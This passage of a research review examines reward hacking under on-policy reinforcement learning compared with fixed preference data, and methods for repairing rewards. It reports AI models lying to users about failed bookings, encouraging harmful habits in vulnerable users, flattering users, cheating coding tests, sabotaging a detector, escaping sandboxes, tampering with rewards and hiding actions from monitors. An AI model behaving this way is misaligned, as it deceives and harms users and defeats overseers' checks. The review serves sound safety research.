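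Wen and colleagues also ran PPO with the true reward. Correctness went up, and the models misled people far less often when they were wrong. The models trained on their own samples in both setups, so on-policy training alone does not explain the harm, which also required a reward that scored convincing mistakes highly.

Training directly on the human judgements might have taught some of the same habits. If Chatbot Arena's voters often preferred confident wrong answers, DPO on their votes would have favoured confidence too. But a model finds the programming exploit, passing two easy tests while failing the rest, by trying programs and seeing which ones pass. It would learn the exploit from a fixed dataset only if the dataset already contained such programs.

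### Ratings from vulnerable users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied training on fresh labels instead of a frozen reward model. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already had safety training, and used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad. In each round, the current policy talked with simulated users, and a language model rated its replies as those users might. KTO then trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations. The simulator had the same weaknesses in every round, even though the ratings were new.

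Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In conversations modelled on therapy, the policy encouraged users to take drugs or steal if they wanted to. As a booking assistant, it told users that failed bookings had succeeded, and users rated it well because they could not see the error message. A simpler method, which only imitated the best-rated conversations, gave similar results but learned more slowly and less reliably.

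In another version of the therapy experiment, only some users were vulnerable. Their profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the others gave good ratings only to sensible advice. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the policy learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits while behaving properly with everyone else.

The closed-form optimum of RLHF suggests why so few vulnerable users are enough for a model to learn to target them. The optimum is computed separately for each prompt, so it doesn't depend on the share of vulnerable users. Suppose the starting model encourages a harmful habit in 1% of its replies. Vulnerable users rate such replies 5 points above the alternatives, other users rate them 5 points below, and the KL weight is 1. At the optimum, the model encourages the habit in 60% of conversations with vulnerable users and almost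 never with others. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the rate across all users rises only from 1% to 1.2%, which would be easy to miss. KTO's loss differs from RLHF's, but a model trained with it can also learn to treat users differently when their details are in the prompt.

This example also shows how on-policy training can make a rare exploit more common. Among the first 10,000 conversations, about 200 would be with vulnerable users, and about two of those would contain a harmful reply. Two good ratings are very little to learn from, but if they make harmful replies slightly more common, each round will contain more of them than the last. A fixed dataset from the starting model would still contain only about two.

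#### Attempts to stop it

Williams and colleagues mixed fixed safety data from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset and from SafeRLHF into every round. Even when this made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. It did improve the model's scores on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, which could have led a developer to conclude that the problem was going away. Those benchmarks were poor at detecting the harmful behaviour anyway. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original.

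Another remedy, which often helped, was to use GPT-4o mini to remove conversations it classified as harmful before each update. In the booking task, though, the policy stopped lying about failed bookings and began steering users away from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The filter had in effect become part of the reward, so training reinforced harmful behavior that the filter missed.

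These users were all simulated, and the researchers picked situations in which they expected trouble. In one of the four settings, users who take harmful advice then have a good experience, a setup the researchers describe as unrealistic. Real users may be harder to exploit, or a policy may have less information about who they are. Paid annotators are usually safer in this respect, because a model normally has no information about the person who will rate its answer and can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share.

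### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter ChatGPT's users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it trains such models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, and that the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

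Adding a user signal can make training encourage flattery even if the primary reward is unchanged. Suppose the primary reward penalises a flattering answer by 1 point and the user signal rewards it by 2. If the user signal has 20% of the weight and the primary reward has the rest, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.4 points. At 40%, flattery raises it by 0.2 points, and training starts to encourage it.

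OpenAI did not publish runs that added each change separately, and it called its explanation an early assessment. It also did not say which model's conversations the ratings came from. If they came from an earlier version of GPT-4o, the ratings were a fixed dataset, and only the answers they helped to score were new. DPO on pairs ranked by the same combined reward would also have favoured flattery, though perhaps less.

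OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same kind of feedback it had just trained on. It tried the update on a small number of users and looked at measures that included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The results were good, as were those of the automated evaluations, none of which tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that decision wrong.

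Whether data counts as fixed or on-policy also depends on the timescale. A developer who repeatedly collects ratings of a released model's outputs and trains the next version on them is running a slow version of Williams and colleagues' loop, even if each dataset is complete before training starts.

### Reward hacking in production coding environments

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They first introduced a pretrained model to ways of cheating, either by training it further on synthetic documents that described them or by mentioning them in its prompts. One method was to end the test program early with a code that signals success. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's real training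 runs, choosing environments that were vulnerable to these exploits. The environments' own tests supplied the reward.

The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training its scores on tests of wider misbehaviour worsened sharply. Training had not directly rewarded this wider misbehaviour, which included cooperating with malicious users, reasoning about harmful goals and pretending to be better aligned than it was. When the researchers asked the model to help build a detector for reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

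Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour. If the model had already learned to cheat, safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in longer tasks with tools. More varied safety training worked better, as did inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. With the right wording, the model still cheated almost every time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. This fits Azarbal and colleagues' finding that models cheated less when the instruction to pass the tests stayed in their training examples.

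As in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, fixed text had supplied the idea, although these documents described the exploits instead of demonstrating them.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related experiment that Anthropic ran that year. Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or reviewers had found hackable. In simulated security exercises, the trained model broke out of its sandbox (the isolated computer it was supposed to stay in) and attacked simulated outside systems. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. The model had made no unauthorised attacks before this training, and it still seemed well behaved afterwards in tests that had no clear grader.

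The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that training on hackable environments caused the change, but it does not show that the model had to find the exploits itself. *School of Reward Hacks* found wider misbehaviour after supervised training on recorded exploits, so training on transcripts of successful cheating might have had a similar effect.

### What a fixed-data arm would add

None of these studies trained a comparison model on fixed preference data alone. They also differ in the source of the reward and in whether the model had seen the exploit beforehand.

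| Case | What supplied the reward | Exploit supplied beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Frozen reward models, or two easy tests | Not deliberately, though the starting model already invented evidence |
| Williams and colleagues | New ratings from a simulator that did not change | No |
| GPT-4o update | Several signals, including users' ratings | Not reported |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | The coding environments' tests | Yes, in documents or prompts |
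| Anthropic's 80 environments | The environments' own graders | Not reported |

An experiment without a fixed-data arm can show that on-policy training produced an exploit, but not what training on fixed data would have done. DPO on the same ratings might have taught the same behaviour. Fixed data might also have led to a different failure, as it did when refusal training made Llama comply with more unsafe requests.

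Williams and colleagues' setup would suit a direct comparison of fixed data and on-policy training. One model could keep training on the first round's conversations and ratings while another trained on new ones each round. Researchers would compare the two models at equal KL divergence and count harmful replies to vulnerable users separately from those to other users.

Fixed data would probably protect well against reward hacking in the therapy task, because a safe starting model rarely writes the replies that vulnerable users reward. It should protect less against an exploit that raters already prefer in the original pairs, such as a confident tone.

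### Pauses in 2026

Some of the clearest signs of reward hacking in production come from developers' explanations of why they interrupted training. In February 2026 Anthropic undid three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. It reports that the model had begun leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before this behaviour and changed the training environments.

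In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month because it was creating new ones faster than it could check them. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of those in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after repairs. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

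#### Incidents during evaluations

The best-known incidents of that summer happened during evaluations, which do not update the model. They show how a trained model behaved, but finding out which part of its training was responsible takes further work. Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository while stating in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not.

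Anthropic had suggested in August that flawed training environments were partly to blame. Its later investigation of Mythos 5's biased reasoning found no single root cause. Such reasoning appeared in reinforcement learning transcripts but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments did not directly reward it. The incidents are therefore much weaker evidence about on-policy training than the February rollback or the experiment with 80 environments.

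#### Stopping and restarting

The exploits led developers to pause training. Anthropic stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and added a classifier to detect attempts to escape. By the end of August, it had resumed most of its reinforcement learning, but some environments remained paused pending manual review or a better classifier.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it did so because its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and because its forthcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. It wanted better isolation, broader monitoring and stronger evidence of alignment before continuing. It estimated that the new monitoring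 takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

These pauses reflect a hazard during training, regardless of how the finished policy behaves. An agent with tools runs commands during on-policy training, so a bad attempt can do damage before anyone scores it. DPO on recorded sessions runs no commands. Someone still has to produce the recordings, but they can do it once, with a weaker model, and inspect the results.

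In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. During the pause it moved the work into offline environments and had its own agents attack them, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI then fixed these weaknesses. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

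The Straits Times, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), reports that two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also discovered a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

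## 2025 to 2026: using on-policy samples to correct the reward

When developers find that a model is exploiting its reward, they usually fix the reward and resume training, as Anthropic did after rolling back three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The case for on-policy training depends on how well such fixes work, because finding an exploit during training is much less useful if the policy soon finds another.

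*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for developers, recommends sampling from the current policy every 2,000 training steps, relabelling the samples and adding them to the reward model's training data. According to the handbook, this closes "the exploit as model finds it". Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support the weaker claim that refreshing the reward usually reduces over-optimisation. In most of these experiments, some over-optimisation remained or came back.

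### The correction loop

The full loop has five steps, and each can fail in its own way.

| Step | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sample answers from the current policy | Computing time and, with agents, the risk of real damage | The exploit is too rare to turn up |
| Look for exploits | Careful reading by people or a strong model | The exploit looks like good work |
| Relabel the answers | Expert time, or a better judge than the old reward | The labeller makes the same mistake as the old reward |
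| Update the reward | Retraining, and storing the older data | The fix is too narrow or introduces a new error |
| Resume training | Some or all of another training run | The policy keeps its old habit or finds a new exploit |

Developers can relabel a random sample of answers without first searching for exploits. This catches errors that nobody suspected, but it yields few labels on rare errors. If an exploit appears in 1% of answers, about 20 of 1,000 random pairs will contain it. Targeted relabelling yields many more labels on each exploit, but only on exploits that someone has noticed.

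Developers must also decide which policy to resume training from. The handbook advises returning to the last checkpoint without the exploit and doubling the KL weight. Returning to that checkpoint discards any useful learning since then, while continuing from the current policy keeps that learning along with the exploit.

### Four rounds of RLHF

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the loop with random samples. As in the 2022 scaling-law study, a large "gold" reward model stood in for human raters. In each of four rounds, a 410-million-parameter policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new proxy reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, and optimised a policy against it with PPO.

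In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original fine-tuned model kept positive gold scores even at high KL divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method the researchers tried. In every round, the proxy's scores matched the gold model's fairly well while the policy's answers resembled the latest data, but the match worsened again as the policy moved away from that data.

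Keeping the pairs from every round worked best. Training the proxy on only the newest 1,000 pairs also beat the first round. Both used the same number of labels, so the improvement must have come from the newer answers. The further gain from keeping all the pairs may come only from having 4,000 of them by the fourth round. Wolf and colleagues did not test 4,000 pairs from the original policy, which would have separated the effect of newer answers from the effect of more data.

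Combining the old reward models worked less well than keeping the old data. With 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores from all rounds did no better than using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter proxies, however, both averaging the scores and taking the lowest came close to the results from pooled data.

Results depended heavily on which policy each round started from, and restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable. When the researchers continued from the latest policy, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a blend of older and newer weights gave steady improvement on average, but runs that had over-optimised badly did not recover.

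According to Wolf and colleagues, the policy failed to recover because its entropy had fallen, meaning that its answers had become less varied. On-policy training can only reinforce answers that the policy produces, so a better reward helps little if the policy no longer produces good ones. A developer may therefore need to undo some training as well as correct the reward.

The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the experiment tested only how well the loop corrects a proxy that extrapolates badly, not whether it can correct biases in the raters.

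### Comparisons with a reference policy

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, studied rewards that people write by hand, for tasks such as controlling traffic or giving insulin. Their method, preference-based reward repair (PBRR), keeps the original reward $\hat r_{\text{proxy}}$ and learns a correction $g$:

$$\hat r_{t+1}=\hat r_{\text{proxy}}+g_t$$

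In each round $t$, the method trains a policy on the current reward, collects preferences between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's, and refits $g$ to all the preferences collected so far. Because $g$ starts at zero, the developer keeps whatever was right about the original reward.

Suppose a racing game's reward gives 10 points for driving in circles through the checkpoints and 4 for finishing the race, and a rater prefers finishing. The correction could raise the reward for finishing or lower the reward for circling. PBRR favours lowering the reward for circling, because it penalises changes to the reward of the preferred behaviour. It also penalises changes to the rewards of pairs that the original reward already ranked correctly. Without these penalties, the corrected rewards overrated the reference policy's mediocre actions, and results were worse and less stable.

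Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four simulated tasks, with simulated preferences and three runs per method. In one task, an agent must water tomatoes, but visiting a sprinkler makes them all look watered, so an agent trained on the original reward never waters them all. On every task except traffic control, PBRR did significantly better than each alternative at some point in training. After the first round of preferences, no alternative did significantly better than PBRR on any task.

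One alternative also learned a correction, but it compared only behaviours of the policy trained on the current reward. It did much worse with the same number of preferences, probably because when a policy always exploits the reward, both behaviours in a pair show the exploit, so the rater cannot express a preference against it. On-policy samples show what the policy does, but the reward model may need an example from outside the policy to learn that something else is better. Even a randomly initialised reference policy worked.

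The method guarantees that the trained policy is at least as good as the reference policy once further rounds stop changing it. By then the rater has compared the two policies, and the repaired reward agrees with the rater. If the trained policy were worse, the repaired reward would favour the reference policy, so training would not have settled on the worse one. The proof assumes that raters are perfectly consistent and judge behaviour by how far it falls short of the best possible, and that the reward fits every comparison. The guarantee is only relative to the reference policy, which may itself be poor.

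The repaired rewards could also train new policies from scratch, unlike some of the learned rewards in the 2018 Atari experiments. But when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained longer against the repaired insulin reward than they had during the repair, patients' results eventually got worse. This did not happen with the traffic and pandemic rewards. A repaired reward may therefore be reliable only up to about the amount of optimisation used during the repair.

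### Retraining on known exploits

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested targeted relabelling on a larger model. Most of them work at Sword Health, a healthcare company. The policy's main task was counselling, which meant reading a conversation with a patient and writing the next reply. The reward model had learned from about 30,000 preferences based on annotations by clinical psychologists. The policy had 35 billion parameters and used about 3 billion at a time.

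The researchers measured true quality with MindEval, a benchmark in which one language model plays a patient and another rates the conversation from 1 to 6. When the model was trained on the reward model alone, its MindEval score rose to 3.69, then fell to 3.37 while the reward model's score kept rising. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", up from almost none.

In a separate run, another language model looked for exploits during training and found 20, including asking several questions at once, giving unrequested lectures on psychology and offering patients menus of options. The researchers used these to build about 15,000 preference pairs from replies sampled during training. Each pair contained a preferred reply with none of the exploits and a rejected reply to the same prompt with at least one. They added these pairs to the original data and retrained the reward model.

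The new reward model did not prevent reward hacking. When the researchers trained a policy against it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. They searched for exploits again and found 15, which they describe as mostly different from the original ones. Judging by the descriptions, however, about six closely match items on the first list, including stacked questions, option menus and restating what the patient has just said. The retraining therefore failed to remove some of the exploits it targeted and left room for new ones.

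One new exploit was replying with a single word or fragment, such as "Night." or "Talk soon." Many of the original exploits had made replies longer, so the new pairs may have taught the reward model to overrate very short replies.

The reward model's accuracy on its test set rose only slightly, from 78.48% to 78.61%. This suggests that the new pairs did not make the model worse at ordinary comparisons, but test accuracy does not show whether a policy can exploit it. Held-out accuracy was an equally poor guide in the earlier DPO experiments.

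#### Where the new labels came from

The relabelling step may explain much of the failure. The researchers chose the preferred replies using the old reward model and a language model that checked for the listed exploits, rather than having psychologists judge the new pairs. Each preferred reply also had to score above the 75th percentile of the old reward model's scores.

This method can carry over the old reward model's errors if they are missing from the list. Suppose the old model overrates praise for the patient's insights, but nobody has listed this as an exploit. Replies above the 75th percentile will then contain more praise than average, and the new pairs will train the new model to reward it. The second list includes calling a patient's observation "really useful" before moving on, although nobody tested whether this exploit arose that way.

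The experiment is therefore good evidence against patching a reward model with a list of known exploits. It is weaker evidence against fresh labels, because the new pairs contained no new human judgements. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the gold model supplied new information in every round, and the proxy improved. The experiments also differ in model size, task and number of rounds, so the source of the labels may not fully explain the different results.

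### Penalties added during training

Baldo and colleagues propose keeping the reward model unchanged and adding penalties while the policy trains. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and can propose one new penalty for a behaviour the reward model seems to favour. A smaller model then checks every reply against the current list, and each listed behaviour it finds lowers the reply's reward model score by 0.5. A penalty leaves the list once no sampled reply triggers it.

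They also tested this on short stories, using a reward model trained on readers' preferences and a creative-writing benchmark scored from 0 to 100.

| Task and reward | Best checkpoint | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

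In both tasks, the policies trained with penalties finished with higher scores than the best checkpoint of ordinary training, so stopping ordinary training at the ideal point would still have produced a worse model by these measures. The scores of the policies trained with penalties still fell slightly from their peaks, by 0.12 in counselling compared with 0.32 without penalties. Some of that fall may be noise, because picking the highest score from many checkpoints partly selects for luck.

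The penalties also helped with the retrained reward model and when the policy had to continue its own conversations with a simulated patient. Multi-turn conversations alone did not prevent reward hacking, even though the reward model's input now showed when the policy was repeating itself.

#### Why early detection matters

The training algorithm draws 16 replies to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A penalty therefore works only if some replies avoid the exploit. If 60% of the replies use the exploit of starting with "Okay", a penalty of 0.5 on each of them lowers the group's average by 0.3. Relative to that average, the penalized replies drop by 0.2 and the others rise by 0.3. If all 16 start with "Okay", the penalty lowers every score equally and has no effect on training.

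Some habits do spread almost that far. By the end of training without penalties, nearly every story the policy wrote contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The share of its private reasoning that named the prompts' source, an online forum, rose from 1% to 59%, although the reward model scores only the finished story.

Rare exploits are harder to catch. The 32 replies include two from each of 16 prompts, and a penalty needs evidence from at least two prompts. If an exploit appears independently in 10% of replies and the model always recognises it, each check has an 84% chance of finding enough evidence. At 1%, the chance is only 4%, so finding it would take about 25 checks on average, or more than 120 of the 200 training steps. A stylistic habit would do little harm in that time, but dangerous advice in 1% of replies might do a lot of harm.

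#### How much the benchmark shows

The same language model proposed the penalties, played the patients and rated the conversations. Two other language models rated the same conversations and also favoured training with penalties, so the result does not depend on one judge. But no clinician rated the trained policies, and the three judges may share preferences that clinicians do not have.

Much of the gain was in style. Over the last quarter of training, the policy trained with penalties was 0.37 points better than the best checkpoint of ordinary training on natural, unformulaic communication, but only 0.07 better on clinical accuracy and 0.03 better on its relationship with the patient.

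The list also contained near-duplicates. Several counselling penalties concern explaining why a technique works, so one explanation could trigger more than one of them. A policy could learn to avoid these explanations even when they would help a patient. The penalties are themselves an imperfect reward, because a model wrote them and its judgments about which popular behaviours are bad may be wrong.

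### Auditing the reward model's internal signals

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) look for exploits before the main training run. One model searches for answers that a frozen reward model overrates, while a classifier called the auditor learns to recognise these answers from the reward model's internal activations. During ordinary RLHF, the auditor then reduces the reward of any answer it flags as a likely exploit.

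The researchers also used the discovered exploits to retrain the reward model, which allows a direct comparison. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing tests with tricks such as hard-coding the expected outputs.

| Training | Sycophancy | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
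| PPO with the original reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| PPO with the retrained reward model | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| PPO with the auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Retraining prevented about three quarters of the increase in sycophancy and just under half of the increase in code gaming. This seems more encouraging than Baldo and colleagues' result, but these figures count the kinds of exploit that the retraining targeted, so a policy that had switched to a different exploit would still score better. GPT-4o's overall preference for the policy's answers also rose with retraining, but only from 62.3% to 64.8%.

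The auditor did better, although code gaming remained nearly five times as common as before reinforcement learning. Beigi and colleagues call retraining a "one-time fix" that a policy can eventually get around, whereas the auditor checks answers throughout training. But the auditor is also frozen during the main run. They expect it to remain effective because it has already faced a model that was trying to evade it. That is plausible but untested for much longer runs.

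The auditor needs the reward model's internal activations, so developers cannot use it with a judge that returns only scores. It also learns what a genuine answer looks like from the original preferred answers. The researchers checked those answers against task-specific measures of quality but acknowledge that flaws in the preference data may need other remedies.

### From fixed data to on-policy training

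Developers often run DPO on fixed preference pairs and then reinforcement learning on the policy's own answers. A common argument for this order is that conservative training on fixed data keeps the policy near answers that the reward model can score reliably, so on-policy training should begin with fewer exploits. Pessimism theory supports the first stage if the data covers a good policy, but its guarantees do not extend to a second stage with a different reward.

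The first stage can also do lasting harm. Khalifa and colleagues' models cheated far more in reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on data with about 1% exploits. Wolf and colleagues' policies often failed to recover from early over-optimisation even when the reward improved. Wolf and colleagues used PPO for the early training, but a policy over-optimised with DPO might have similar trouble.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that conservative DPO makes later reward hacking worse. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on UltraFeedback at three KL weights, where a higher weight should keep the policy closer to its reference. They then trained each policy on GSM8K school mathematics problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward, and measured the true reward as the share of correct final answers.

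| DPO's KL weight | Reported hacking damage |
|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 |

Their explanation is that a high KL weight makes the policy's answers less varied, the answers then fall where the reward models disagree, and on-policy training exploits the disagreement. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the experiment gives it little support.

#### Three points and an unstable measure

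The paper reports a perfect rank correlation between the KL weight and the damage, with $p<0.05$, but with only three settings, a perfect increasing order would occur by chance one time in six. It has no error bars or repeated runs to show how much the damage varies at the same setting. The paper also fits a three-parameter curve to the three points and uses it to recommend KL weights below about 1.08, though it acknowledges that any such curve fits three points exactly. Even its lowest setting is about three times the 0.1 that Guo and colleagues used for DPO.

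The damage measure has more serious problems. It starts from a gap between the proxy reward and the true reward at training step $t$, each divided by its starting value:

$$\mathcal{G}(t)=\frac{\bar r_{\text{proxy}}(t)}{|\bar r_{\text{proxy}}(0)|+\varepsilon}-\frac{\bar r_{\text{true}}(t)}{|\bar r_{\text{true}}(0)|+\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon \approx 1.2\times10^{-7}$ prevents division by zero. The reported damage is the area under the positive part of this gap over the run. But the gap was mostly negative, so the measure leaves out most of each run. The paper interprets a negative gap as the proxy overestimating performance, but by this formula it means the true reward rose more, relative to its starting value, than the proxy did.

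At the lowest KL weight, the gap swung to about −3 million. The formula can produce such a number if the policy solved none of the problems in its first evaluation, because a later accuracy of 36% would then count as $0.36/(1.2\times10^{-7})$, or about 3 million. Any later evaluation with even one correct answer would make the gap hugely negative, and the measure would record no damage at that point. The lowest setting might therefore have scored best because of its starting accuracy. The paper does not give the starting accuracies, so this is only a possibility, but a measure that can behave this way is a poor basis for ranking three runs.

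#### A confounded comparison

The on-policy stage also differed between the settings. It included a penalty for moving away from the DPO policy, with a weight of

$$\kappa(\beta)=\frac{\beta}{Q+\varepsilon}$$

where $\beta$ is the KL weight from the DPO stage and $Q$ measures how far the policy has already moved. At the same value of $Q$, the most conservative setting had a penalty 7.7 times as strong as the least conservative one. The results therefore cannot separate the effect of conservative DPO from the effect of a stronger penalty afterwards. A strong penalty might, for example, have kept the policy from getting better at mathematics, which would widen the gap even if the policy had not exploited the reward models more.

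#### Evidence against the proposed mechanism

Before on-policy training, all three policies had entropies of about 0.81 to 0.82, which does not support the claim that conservative training made the answers much less varied. The most conservative policy gained a little entropy during on-policy training, although the paper's theory section describes it as losing the most.

The theory is also inconsistent. The paper's proposition is that entropy never rises as the KL weight rises, but the derivation in the appendix shows that it never falls. A simple case supports the appendix. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two answers half the time, and their rewards are 1 and 0. At the optimum for a weight of 0.310, the better answer has a probability of 96% and the entropy is 0.16 nats. At a weight of 2.379, the probability is 60% and the entropy is 0.67 nats. The higher weight keeps the policy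 closer to the reference, which in this case makes its answers more varied.

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that conservative training pushes answers away from the reward models' training data, but they measured the opposite. The most conservative policy's answers were slightly closer to that data than the least conservative policy's (a distance of 0.163 compared with 0.175). The reward models disagreed more about the most conservative policy's answers (2.09 compared with 1.80), which they attribute to an interaction with low diversity. That might be worth investigating, but with only one policy per setting, it could also be chance.

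A better experiment would use the same on-policy penalty for every starting policy, repeat each run several times and report the proxy and true rewards separately. It would also include a policy trained without DPO, which is needed to show whether training on fixed data first is safer than going straight to on-policy training.
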